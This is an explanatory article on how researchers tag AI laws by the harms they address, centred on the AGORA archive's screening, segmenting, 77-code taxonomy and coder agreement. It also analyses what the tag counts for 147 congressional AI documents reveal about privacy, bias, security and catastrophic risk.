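# Tagging AI laws by type of harm: what the counts show about which risks are addressed

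## What it means to tag a law by harm

Tagging laws by harm is a way to measure which risks a body of legislation addresses. Researchers collect laws, bills and policies on artificial intelligence (AI), read each one against a fixed list of risks, and mark the risks it addresses. They then count how many documents address each risk, such as privacy, bias or AI-assisted weapons.

Tagging laws by harm is appealing because there are too many bills for most people to read. US state legislatures took up 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 alone, according to a count cited in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a survey of state AI policy. If a coder (a person or, increasingly, a language model) reads the bills once and records in a table which harms each one addresses, others can use the table to see what worries legislators most.

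Tagging laws by harm takes four steps. Researchers first choose the documents, called the corpus. They then list the risks to look for and define each one, which gives them a taxonomy. For every pair of document and risk, a coder decides whether the document addresses the risk and, if it does, attaches the matching label, called a tag or code. Finally, researchers count the documents tagged with each risk. A corpus of 100 documents and a taxonomy of 20 risks require 2,000 decisions, which fill a grid with one row per document and one column per risk, and each column's total is the count for that risk. Coders make 77 such decisions about each document in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, according to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*.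 Some of the 77 tags name risks and harms, while others record policy tools, penalties and sectors of the economy.

### One bill, tagged

Here is a short invented bill:

> No employer may use software to rank job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for differences in outcome by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and must tell applicants about the software ten days before using it. An employer who breaks this rule pays a fine of up to $500.

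New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, serves as an example. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit. A coder with a typical list of risks might tag it as follows.

| Tag | Attach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | The audit tests for differences by race and sex |
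| Transparency | Yes | Employers must publish a summary and notify applicants |
| Violation of rights | Arguable | The text never mentions rights, though discrimination infringes them |
| Privacy | No | Nothing limits what employers do with applicants' data |
| Reliability | No | The audit does not check whether the software picks good workers |
| Physical safety | No | The text concerns no bodily injury |
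| Mass-casualty misuse; loss of control | No | The text concerns neither |

The bias tag is easy to assign, because Arnold and colleagues use a nearly identical sentence about hiring audits as their example of text that justifies it. The rights tag is harder, because AGORA's coders may base a tag on what a text states or "clearly and directly implies", and two careful readers can disagree about what a bias audit implies.

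Small changes in wording can also change a decision. The real law, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, makes employers disclose on request what data the tool collects and how long they keep it. If the bill included that clause, "no" on privacy would no longer be obvious. The "no" on reliability would stand even for the real law because, as the civil liberties group NYCLU complains, bias audits don't show whether hiring tools work.

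AGORA's coders consider only a law's operative text, meaning the parts that have practical effect, and skip preambles and findings. If the bill opened with a finding that AI may one day endanger humanity, it would get no further tag. How strict a law is makes no difference either. A bill that banned ranking software outright on grounds of discrimination would get the same bias tag as one that sets a $500 penalty.

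### One label or many

Political scientists sorted laws this way long before anyone applied the method to AI. The US Policy Agendas Project, which grew out of a codebook by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, covers every US public law since 1948. Its offshoot, the Comparative Agendas Project, applies one coding scheme to bills, laws, hearings and speeches in many countries. The scheme has about 20 major topics and 220 subtopics. Coders train until they agree with earlier coders about 95% of the time on the major topic and 75% on the subtopic, according to the Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019). Still, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues warn in *CAP Topics* (2025) of "coding drift" as national teams struggle to fit their countries' policies into the common scheme.

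These projects record what a law is about, which differs slightly from the harm it is meant to prevent. An act that funds AI research, for example, has a topic but may address no harm. Unlike most AI exercises, these projects also allow each law "one and only one content code" (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2015, *Public Laws Data Codebook*). The invented hiring bill would go under code 200, general civil rights, which includes employment discrimination that affects several groups at once, and its transparency rules would not be recorded. When a document splits evenly between two major topics, coders pick the one with the lower number, a rule the codebook calls arbitrary.

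A single label does have one convenience, which is that the shares add up to 100%. With many labels they don't. Take ten imaginary bills, of which six address security, five privacy, four bias and one loss of control. The shares are 60%, 50%, 40% and 10%, and they sum to 160%. Nothing has gone wrong. Write $x_{ij}=1$ if document $i$ carries tag $j$ and $0$ if it does not, and let $s_j$ be the share of the $N$ documents that carry tag $j$. Then

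$$\sum_j s_j \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j x_{ij},$$

and the right-hand side is just the average number of tags per document. Here it is 1.6.

For the same reason, nobody can add the counts for two risks to find how many documents address either one. Five privacy bills and four bias bills need not make nine bills. If all four bias bills also deal with privacy, there are only five; if none does, there are nine. The general rule is

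$$|P \cup B| = |P| + |B| - |P \cap B|,$$

where $P$ and $B$ are the sets of privacy and bias bills, and a published bar chart of column totals usually leaves out the last term. Real laws do overlap like this. Hayden discusses Connecticut's SB 1295 under both automated decision-making and data privacy, and Texas's HB 149 under both chatbots and data privacy.

This matters most for catastrophic risk, because taxonomies tend to spread it over several tags. A bill that covers both biological weapons and loss of control would count twice if someone added those columns. Dividing by the total number of tags would bring the shares back to 100%, but in the ten-bill example privacy would drop from 50% of bills to 31% of tags. It would drop further if coders found more security provisions, although no bill's privacy provisions had changed.

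### Other choices that move the numbers

A coder can tag a document as a whole or in parts. If one section of a 300-section defence act deals with biased hiring software, tagging the whole act adds one to the bias count, the same as a three-sentence bill on bias would. Tagging by section adds one section on bias and 299 on other things. One Policy Agendas Project dataset splits large laws into their titles and treats each title as equal to a small law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses smaller units, keeping one record per section and tagging it with every applicable area. AGORA's coders also usually tag by segment, but the record for each document lists every tag that applies to any of its segments, according to *Documentation* by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET team behind the archive. Counting documents from those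 records therefore still gives the defence act and the short bill equal weight.

Taggers also have to choose between yes-or-no tags and graded scores. MIT researchers who recoded AGORA's documents against a list of 24 AI risks used a scale from 1 to 3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on their scores, reports that "good coverage" requires clear and specific references to the risk and at least several sentences of description. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a scale from 0 to 3 on which the top score requires an enforcement mechanism. The invented bill has a fine, so it would probably get Franklin's top score for bias, but it may say too little about bias to get the top MIT score. A long voluntary standard could get the top MIT score but not Franklin's.

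Whether to count bills or only enacted laws may matter more than any of this. Of the 1,136 state bills in Hayden's figures, 136 became law, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. A count of bills mostly measures what individual legislators wanted to propose, but limiting it to what passed leaves a much smaller sample. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a scheme for comparing AI regulation across countries, also criticizes the use of "AI regulation" for both binding law and voluntary guidance, because citizens may think the law protects them when it does not.

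### Four groups of risk

Since every exercise has its own taxonomy, comparing them takes some coarser groups. Four will do here.

- **Catastrophic and systemic risks.** These are misuse of AI to cause mass casualties, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon; capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks; and loss of human control over an AI system. "Systemic" has a special sense in the EU's AI Act, where it means large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Elsewhere it usually means a risk that spreads through a whole system, such as an economy.
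- **Privacy.** Here the concern is the collection, exposure or misuse of personal information.
- **Bias.** This group covers outputs that treat people worse because of race, sex or a similar characteristic.
- **Reliability or safety of products.** The concern is whether a system works as intended in ordinary use without injuring anyone. A diagnostic tool that misses tumours belongs here.

Existing tags sometimes combine these categories. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, AGORA's "safety" tag covers both laws meant to ensure that military systems can operate without GPS and a law that orders a review of protections against AI-enabled biological attacks. The former concern product safety and the latter concerns catastrophic misuse, but a total for "safety" counts them together.

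A deeper difficulty is that the groups mix kinds of harm with degrees of severity. "Privacy" is a kind of harm, while "catastrophic" is a level of severity that any kind of harm can in principle reach. If a government used AI to track every citizen and imprison its critics, that would be a privacy harm and arguably a catastrophe too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reports of AI failures, separates the two by scoring each of 13 kinds of harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, instead sets a threshold of severity, which Hayden gives as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

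Most tag lists for laws have no such second scale, partly because of where their categories came from. Arnold and colleagues adapted AGORA's harm tags from categories that CSET researchers developed for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm. CSET first sorts these harms into tangible ones, which an observer can verify, and intangible ones. This suits a record of past events but gives little reason to add a separate category for disasters that haven't happened. AGORA's tag for harm to physical health covers "death, injury, or a reduction in lifespan" and specifies no number, so a rule about a faulty surgical robot and a rule about engineered pandemics can carry the same tag.

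### What the counts are supposed to settle

The counts are meant to show which risks AI law addresses, and in particular how often it addresses catastrophic and systemic risks compared with the other three groups. People expect quite different answers.

Some people expect the law to neglect catastrophic risks, with almost no laws tagged for weapons or loss of control. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports an MIT-led survey in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. It adds that most governance frameworks are still voluntary or only state principles.

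Others expect AI laws to neglect people whom AI already harms. The NYCLU, for example, criticized Local Law 144 because its audits do not have to test for bias by disability, age or pregnancy. Tags are poor at detecting this kind of gap, since the law gets the same bias tag whether it protects two groups or ten.

A third camp thinks counting AI laws is the wrong way to see which risks are addressed, because older and more general laws already cover many of them. Hayden notes that discrimination is illegal in every state and that laws against algorithmic discrimination mostly restate that ban for AI. Local Law 144 fits this view because it sets no minimum score for audited tools, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, and complaints of actual discrimination go to the city's human rights commission. AGORA excludes such general laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the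 list of older laws with some bearing on AI might never end.

That exclusion is defensible, but it makes a low count hard to interpret. A small number of AI laws on bias could mean that legislators do not care about bias, or that they think laws passed decades ago already address it. The second explanation is much less plausible for loss of control over an AI system, because no civil rights act or privacy statute was written to prevent that. Equal counts for bias and loss of control therefore would not show that the law protects people equally well against both.

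## AGORA: how the archive chooses and codes documents

Excluding general laws is one of several decisions that shape AGORA before anyone attaches a tag. Those decisions also affect the work of researchers who reuse the archive, including the MIT team. Staff collect each document, screen it, divide it into parts and tag it, and then a second person reviews the tags.

### Collecting and screening documents

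AGORA's staff find candidate documents by hand or with saved searches. For US federal law, they rely mostly on Congress.gov, the official database of bills, and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. They also consult trackers run by other organizations, such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and researchers' informal lists on subjects such as Chinese AI regulation. Arnold and colleagues attribute this mix of sources to the "decentralized, largely ad-hoc" way people currently track AI governance.

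A screener admits a document if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. The word "substantively" rules out documents that mention AI only in passing, in a bill's findings, or in the explanatory text accompanying a new regulation. Documents that never use the phrase "artificial intelligence" can still qualify, including laws on autonomous vehicles, synthetic media or algorithmic decision-making.

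The word "directly" excludes laws of general application, even those that plainly affect AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives civil rights law, securities regulation and tort law (the rules on compensating people for injuries) as examples. It says that a list of such laws would be long, and that people may disagree about whether a particular one applies to AI at all. Screeners do accept newer documents that apply a general law to AI, so they would include federal guidance on how the Civil Rights Act applies to racially discriminatory AI. An agency can therefore add to AGORA's count on bias by explaining a law that was already in force.

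One person screens each document and may consult colleagues in difficult cases. Arnold and colleagues hoped to assign two screeners to each document if they had the capacity. A second screener would be useful because outsiders can dispute the tags on a document in AGORA but cannot easily spot a wrongly rejected document, which does not appear in the dataset.

### Splitting up large laws

Some laws are mostly about other subjects but address AI in a few places. AGORA's staff call these "packages", and the usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the long law on defence programmes that Congress passes each year. Staff enter each part that concerns AI as a separate document.

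The parts can be quite small. Section 346 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires a Defense Department official to design a pilot programme that uses AI to improve aerial refuelling. Section 513 of the 2021 act allows grants for teaching students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps and lists AI as one of 13 subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory treats each of these two sections as a separate document.

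A real defence act therefore takes up as many rows of the grid as it has separate AI provisions, unlike the imaginary 300-section act earlier, which took up one. A three-sentence bill on hiring software still takes up one row. This greatly affects counts of federal law, since most of the 147 AI documents that the Observatory drew from Congress's enactments are pieces of NDAAs.

Staff usually divide each document further into segments for tagging, which often match the sections or subsections of the text. They tag a minority of documents only as a whole, which makes it harder to tell which passage justified which tag.

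### Tagging and review

A language model drafts a summary of each document and segment, but people assign the tags. An annotator reads the full document and goes through it segment by segment, ignoring anything unrelated to AI or without practical effect. According to its documentation, the Observatory may later use a model to assign provisional tags.

California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, shows how the rule about operative text applies. The legislature warns in its findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Annotators must disregard that warning, but they can still tag the law for these dangers because its operative chapter defines "catastrophic risk" to include them and requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce that risk.

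Tagging can also miss what a law's definitions add, because annotators tag each segment "standing alone", without considering how the law defines its terms elsewhere. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one section and sets out most of the duties in others. An annotator who follows the instruction strictly will see a duty to assess "catastrophic risk" but not the weapons or deaths that the phrase covers. The section with the definition can still earn the relevant tags, which then apply to the whole document because its record combines the tags of all its segments. A count of documents would therefore be accurate, but a count of segments would probably understate how much of SB 53 concerns catastrophe.

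Combining tags in this way also makes long documents more likely to be mistagged, since a wrong tag on any segment marks the whole document. Suppose annotators wrongly attach a certain tag to 1% of segments, and these errors are independent. A document with 20 segments then has a chance of $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of carrying that tag by mistake.

The second annotator, called the validator, reviews each document in full to catch such errors. The validator discusses any disagreements with the first annotator, and AGORA's leadership settles any that remain. Everyone on the team annotates some documents and validates others, so one person's habits don't dominate either stage. The team also keeps a searchable record of past questions and answers so that people can treat similar cases alike.

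Some records in the public dataset have not been through all these steps. Staff publish a record as soon as its document passes screening and update it later, and fields in the record show how far along it is. AGORA's record of SB 53 lists 16 governance strategies and two incentives for compliance, with a notice that its tags have not yet been validated. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* carries a similar notice on its summary. Users can filter out unvalidated records, but most laws on catastrophic risk are recent, so a strict filter may remove some of the laws they want to count.

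### The 77 codes

AGORA's taxonomy has 77 codes in five groups. The first group covers risk factors, which are characteristics of an AI system that make it more or less likely to cause harm. The second covers harms, which are the damaging consequences that a document is meant to prevent. For example, poor security is a risk factor, and money lost because of it is a harm. The third and largest group covers governance strategies, such as requiring evaluations, ordering disclosures or setting up new institutions. The other two cover incentives for compliance, such as fines and subsidies, and the sectors where people use AI, such as transport or health care.

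Arnold and colleagues adapted the risk factors from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definitions below combine the codebook excerpt in their paper with the Emerging Technology Observatory's analyses, including *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA*.

| Risk-factor code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Bias | Undesirable biases in a system's outputs, including by race or gender |
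| Privacy | Use of personally identifiable information by AI systems, and protections for it |
| Transparency | Whether and how people affected by a system, or interested in it, can get relevant information about it |
| Interpretability and explainability | How well people can understand a system's workings and outputs |
| Reliability | Whether a system performs normally under expected conditions over a given period |
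| Safety | Possible damage to human life, health, property or the environment |
| Security | Vulnerabilities of AI systems and their supply chain, with a narrower code for cybersecurity |

NIST wrote its framework to help organizations build and use trustworthy systems. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an explainer from the privacy group EPIC, it calls for regular testing of validity, reliability, transparency, accountability, safety, security and fairness. These are mostly qualities of a good system, but some of the most serious worries about AI concern systems that work very well. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen could be reliable, secure and unbiased, and of the codes in the table, only safety clearly applies to it.

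The harm codes come from a different source, the CSET AI Harm Framework. Hoffmann and Frase designed it for studying reports of AI failures and describe it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Their definition of AI harm requires four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company; harm to that entity, or a reasonable chance of it; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. When a driverless train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check, the accident didn't qualify, although the train used AI.

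The framework suggests the following categories and lets users add others. Most of the descriptions come from the version that CSET wrote for the AI Incident Database.

| Harm category | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health or safety | Tangible | Death, any injury, or a shorter life |
| Financial loss | Tangible | Being unable to keep, have or get something monetary |
| Property, infrastructure or environment | Tangible | Physical damage, pollution, or infrastructure that works less well |
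| Detrimental content | Intangible | Misinformation, hate speech and similar material |
| Differential treatment | Intangible | Unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic |
| Rights and democratic norms | Intangible | Violations of civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms |
| Privacy | Intangible | Infringements of privacy |

AGORA's harm codes follow this list fairly closely. They include harm to health or safety, financial loss, harm to infrastructure, detrimental content, and violation of rights or liberties. However, Hoffmann and Frase class biased treatment and privacy violations as harms, while AGORA also has codes for bias and privacy among its risk factors. Someone who looked only at AGORA's harm totals could therefore miss much of what the archive records about both.

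The framework covers potential harm as well as harm that has already happened. But CSET developed it while annotating about 100 incidents, and Hoffmann and Frase say they chose the categories of intangible harm because annotators had come across them. Hoffmann and Frase also left severity and spread to future work, so the version for the incident database puts scraped skin in the same category as a death.

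### Where a catastrophe provision would go

Arnold and colleagues and the Observatory's analyses describe no risk or harm code specifically for catastrophe, loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. Annotators have to tag a provision on one of these dangers with the nearest general code, which differs from one danger to another.

Biological weapons are the easiest case to tag, because the Emerging Technology Observatory already lists a review of protections against biological attacks under safety. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, a federal bill in AGORA, would order a health official to assess threats to public health and national security from advances in AI and other technologies. It would presumably get the safety tag too, along with the tag for harm to health or safety. A provision on weapons might also get the sector code for military and public safety,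 but that code covers everything from intelligence to disaster response.

AGORA would probably tag a law on cyberattacks by AI under security, and would add the tag for harm to infrastructure if the law covered attacks on the power grid. The security tag could therefore include both laws against attacks *by* AI systems and laws against attacks *on* them.

AGORA has no obvious harm tag for loss of control. One of the three dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The safety tag fits if the annotator thinks the text "clearly and directly" implies damage to people or property. The reliability tag fits loosely, since a model that escapes its developer's control isn't performing normally. Harm tags are easier to justify for SB 53 because the law calls an incident catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious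 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A bill that required developers to keep control of their models without saying why might get a tag for evaluation or some other governance strategy, but no harm tag.

On this reading, SB 53 would carry tags for safety, security and harm to health, and so would a law requiring delivery drones to pass crash tests and resist hackers. Those tags don't distinguish the two laws, so tag totals can't show how many documents in AGORA address catastrophic risk. The archive's full text is more useful for this, because users can search it for words like "biological" or recode the documents against a more suitable list, as the MIT researchers did.

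### How often coders agree

Arnold and colleagues tested whether different people would assign the same tags. They gave each of 21 instruments, of various types and jurisdictions, to two teams of an annotator and a validator, with no overlap in members. Each team made 77 decisions per instrument, which gave 1,617 pairs of decisions to compare. Because each team had already settled its own disagreements, the test measured the reliability of finished records, not of individual readers.

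Arnold and colleagues report an average agreement of .83 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement. Scores for individual codes ranged from .43 to 1. They call this agreement "variable but generally substantial."

Statistics of this kind try to discount the agreement that people would reach by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of documents on which the two pairs agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, the score is

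$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, uses the same formula as AC1 but estimates chance agreement differently. The difference matters most for rare codes.

Suppose one pair applies a code to one of 21 documents and the other pair never applies it. They agree on 20 documents, so raw agreement is 95%. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each pair applies the code. At these rates, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of documents that the pairs tagged. Here $\pi$ is 1/42, so chance agreement is under 5% and AC1 is about .95.

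Both scores describe the same 21 pairs of decisions. Researchers often prefer AC1 for lopsided data because a kappa of 0 seems harsh when two pairs of coders disagreed only once. But the AC1 of .95 is misleading as a measure of whether coders can recognize what the code describes. One pair found it once and the other pair missed it, so they agreed only on cases where neither pair found it. If both pairs had overlooked it in every document, AC1 would have been 1.

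Many of AGORA's codes are rarely used. In May 2024 the median instrument carried 8 of the 77 codes and the average was 10.2, or about 13% of the list. Two people who attached tags at random at that rate would agree on about 77% of decisions. A more informative measure would take the documents that either pair tagged with a code and give the share that both pairs tagged. Arnold and colleagues don't report this share or say which codes scored lowest.

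The published agreement statistics also look inconsistent. Besides AC1, the paper reports Guilford's g, with an average of 91.4 and a minimum of 71.4, apparently in percent. For yes-or-no codes, g equals $2p_o - 1$, and AC1 can't be lower than g because its estimate of chance agreement never exceeds one half. Yet the reported AC1 is lower than the reported g. The figures fit if 91.4 and 71.4 are percentages of raw agreement, since $2 \times .914 - 1 = .83$ and $2 \times .714 - 1 = .43$. If so, the pairs agreed on about 91% of decisions overall and on 15 of 21 documents for the worst code, and the .83 reported as AC1 is really g. The true AC1 would be somewhat higher, but the problem with rare codes would remain.

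Some tags are probably more reliable than others. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators of AI incidents agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers might say the fans were merely disappointed, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. It is similarly unclear what counts as a violation of rights when tagging laws. If AGORA's annotators resemble CSET's in this respect, AGORA's counts for harm to health are more reliable than its counts for harm to rights.

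The test is also becoming outdated. In July 2024, AGORA's public tags still applied to whole instruments, and tagging by segment became the normal practice later. The test did not cover screening either, because all 21 instruments were already in the archive.

### Size and coverage

When AGORA opened in beta in July 2024, it had only 168 fully annotated instruments. Of these, 140 (83%) were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The other 28 came from US states and localities, the Chinese central government and the European Commission. A further 278 instruments had passed screening and were being annotated. The abstract on the official page for Arnold and colleagues' paper gives a launch figure of over 330 instruments, which presumably includes some unfinished records. The official release followed in December 2024 (Price 2024, *New Research Tool*).

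By April 2026 the archive held more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET. The Emerging Technology Observatory released the newest version of the data, *AGORA Dataset* (2026), on June 16. CSET announced in *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* that teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University would join Purdue University in finding, screening and annotating documents.

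Early on, annotators concentrated on adopted federal laws and regulations, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now describes the roughly 1,000 documents as predominantly proposals, in English and from the US, with a federal majority. Totals for the whole archive therefore mostly reflect what American legislators and officials have proposed. Each record shows whether a document is proposed, enacted or defunct, so users can count enacted law separately.

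Federal coverage is the most systematic. The Observatory aims to include every relevant federal law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020, every relevant executive order since then, and other agency documents that attract wide interest, with a delay of a few months at most. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* says only that AGORA covers "most" of the federal laws and regulations. For everything else, staff collect documents as they come across them, and the Observatory warns that the results may be neither complete nor representative. When the Observatory examined California's 2024 legislation, AGORA contained only eight of the 18 AI laws the state had enacted that year.

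## 147 AI laws enacted by Congress, counted in AGORA's tags

AGORA covers federal law more thoroughly than anything else, so its tags are most informative about Congress. Mina Narayanan and Sonali Subbu Rathinam analysed these tags in two parts for the Emerging Technology Observatory in July 2025. They used the 147 documents in AGORA that came from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The count excludes executive orders, agency rules and bills that never passed.

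The 147 "laws" are documents drawn from 24 statutes. According to Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 111 of the documents, or 76%, are parts of the annual defence acts (NDAAs), and the act for fiscal year 2023 supplied the most. Five of these acts became law in the period, for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The other 36 come from 19 ordinary statutes, on subjects that include energy conservation and airport operations. Counted by statute, defence acts would make up only 5 of the 24, or about a fifth.

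AGORA splits up defence acts, which has a large effect on the tag totals. If half of the 36 civilian documents carried a certain tag and no defence document did, the total would be 18. A tag that appeared on only one in six defence documents would match that total. The combined count can therefore make a major subject of civilian AI law look minor.

The imbalance has probably grown since. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. That is one more than the number of civilian laws in the original count, which covers more than five years. Adding those sections would raise the defence share to 148 of 184 documents, or 80%, not counting any civilian laws passed since March 2025.

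The count also includes documents that barely mention AI. For example, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 1509* (2021), a long provision on military cyber operations, mentions AI once, in a list of emerging technologies that also includes 5G networks and cloud services.

The most common sector tag is "government: military and public safety". Much of the legislation with this tag is routine. One section of the 2023 defence act requires the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy promoting AI tools that people can use without writing code. A section of the 2021 act requires the Coast Guard to look into unmanned vessels and satellite tracking.

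### Studies, grants and few requirements

The most common governance strategies in the 147 documents are ordering reports (tagged as government studies), paying for research and training (government support), having agencies carry out assessments (evaluations), telling agencies to write further guidance (governance development) and bringing people together to talk (convening). Performance requirements, pilot projects and new institutions are much rarer. The new institutions range from a working group on computing infrastructure to an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency.

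The "evaluation" tag often covers provisions that don't require anyone to check whether an AI system might hurt people, including two that the Observatory uses as examples. The Observatory illustrates impact assessments with the Coast Guard section, which requires a report every two years on how the new technology affects the service's "mission effectiveness". Its example of a conformity assessment comes from an order to speed up how the Defense Department sets requirements for new equipment, which includes a process to "rapidly validate" whether commercial products meet military needs.

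Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam conclude that Congress may care more about harnessing AI's potential than about its downsides, because fewer documents mention a risk or harm than propose strategies such as government support, convening or institution-building. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Almost any law orders a report, funds something or sets up an office, and AGORA has more codes for strategies than for anything else, so nearly every AI law will contain a strategy whether or not it mentions a risk. Even a law devoted entirely to the dangers of AI would add one document to both counts.

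The strategies Congress chose are better evidence for their conclusion. A legislature worried mainly about AI's dangers would presumably set more requirements for AI systems and award fewer scholarships.

They also find that about twice as many documents address risk factors as address harms, and suggest that Congress emphasizes risks over harms. Another explanation is that legislators often name a weakness in a system without stating the damage it could cause. For example, a later provision, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The record has tags for security and cybersecurity but none for harm. Legislators surely feared the consequences of such a theft, but they didn't write them down, so annotators had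 no harm to tag.

At most 147 documents can carry a risk tag, so the two-to-one ratio means that at most about 74 can carry a harm tag, and at least half have none. The ratio doesn't show how many documents have neither kind of tag, because many may carry both. For example, if 80 documents had a risk tag and 40 had a harm tag, anywhere from 27 to 67 would have neither.

### Security first, privacy and bias further down

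The table gives the leading tags in each group. The provisions in the last column are the Observatory's own examples.

| Tag | Group | Position | What tagged provisions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Risk factor | First | Protect military AI systems and the AI supply chain |
| Reliability | Risk factor | Second | Create standards and testbeds for robust systems |
| Safety | Risk factor | Third | Help military systems operate without GPS; review protections against biological attacks |
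| Harm to health or safety | Harm | Top three | Govern the use of drones and autonomous weapons; study AI's effects on children |
| Violation of rights or liberties | Harm | Top three | Study online exploitation and deepfakes; investigate Chinese AI firms that support camps in Xinjiang |
| Harm to infrastructure | Harm | Top three | Assess threats from drone swarms and cyber operations; strengthen the electric grid |

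More than half of the documents tagged for security concern cybersecurity. Privacy and bias, which are among the most familiar complaints about AI, both rank below the top three risk factors.

The defence acts are the obvious reason for this ranking. An army that buys a drone wants to know whether an enemy can hack it and whether it will work in bad conditions, and has less reason to ask about bias. Congress passes a defence act every year and has no similar annual law on employment, housing or credit, so the ranking is poor evidence that Congress thinks security matters more than bias in AI generally.

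Defence provisions also change what the harm tags mean. The tag for harm to health or safety includes rules on weapons that are supposed to injure people, which a reader thinking of faulty medical devices might not expect. The infrastructure tag covers threat assessments of drone swarms, where the danger comes from an adversary's use of AI. Someone who wants to know how well federal law protects the public from commercial AI products would have to exclude these documents first.

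Some privacy concerns also appear under a different tag. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title V, Section 589F* requires a study of "cyberexploitation" of service members and their families, which includes accessing someone's personal information without authorization to misuse it. The study also covers predatory loans, extremist messages and deepfakes. Most people would call at least part of this a privacy problem, but the Emerging Technology Observatory uses the section as an example of a law that addresses violations of rights or liberties. AGORA's privacy code is narrower and covers how AI systems use personal information.

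The civilian laws contain similar material on deepfakes. The *IOGAN Act* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2020) directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media, including ways to detect it and to watermark generated content. The Observatory lists the act under detrimental content, although the act supports research on deepfakes without forbidding anyone to make or share them.

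### Two provisions and the words behind their tags

The first provision comes from the 2025 defence act and the second is a civilian law. AGORA's public records list the tags for each, but the matches below between tags and particular words are inferences from the text.

The defence provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069 ("Biodefense posture reviews")* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), requires the Secretary of Defense to review the department's defences against biological threats by the end of 2026 and again by the end of 2029. Only one of the nine elements in each review mentions AI.

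The civilian law is the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act. It requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal employees who buy and manage technology. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Training Act* lists the law's tags.

| Provision | Wording | Tag it probably earned |
|---|---|---|
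| Biodefence review | "biological attacks", in the element on AI | Safety; harm to health or safety |
| Biodefence review | A "comprehensive examination" of policies and programmes | Evaluation |
| Biodefence review | A copy of each review for congressional committees | Government study or report |
| Biodefence review | Recommendations on authorities and coordination | Governance development |
| AI Training Act | A yearly training programme for the workforce | Support for the AI workforce |
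| AI Training Act | Measuring participation and collecting feedback | Evaluation |
| AI Training Act | "discrimination and risks to privacy", as a required topic | None |
| AI Training Act | AI that is "reliable, safe, and trustworthy", as a required topic | None |

The biodefence provision's safety tag depends on an ambiguous phrase. The department must identify its methods "to address biological attacks with emerging artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities", where "with" could mean that the attackers use AI or that the department does. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam take the first reading and describe the section as a review of protections against AI-enabled attacks. On the second reading, the section is about using AI for defence, and the document doesn't address catastrophic misuse of AI. The safety tag would then be hard to justify, because it concerns damage an AI system might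 do.

The AI Training Act has five tags, all for governance strategies. Besides the two in the table, they cover government studies, research and development, and new institutions. Some of the five seem to be applied too broadly. AGORA's evaluation tag is for evaluating AI systems, or processes that include AI, but the act only calls for evaluating a training course. The act also has a research and development tag, though it doesn't order or fund any research on AI.

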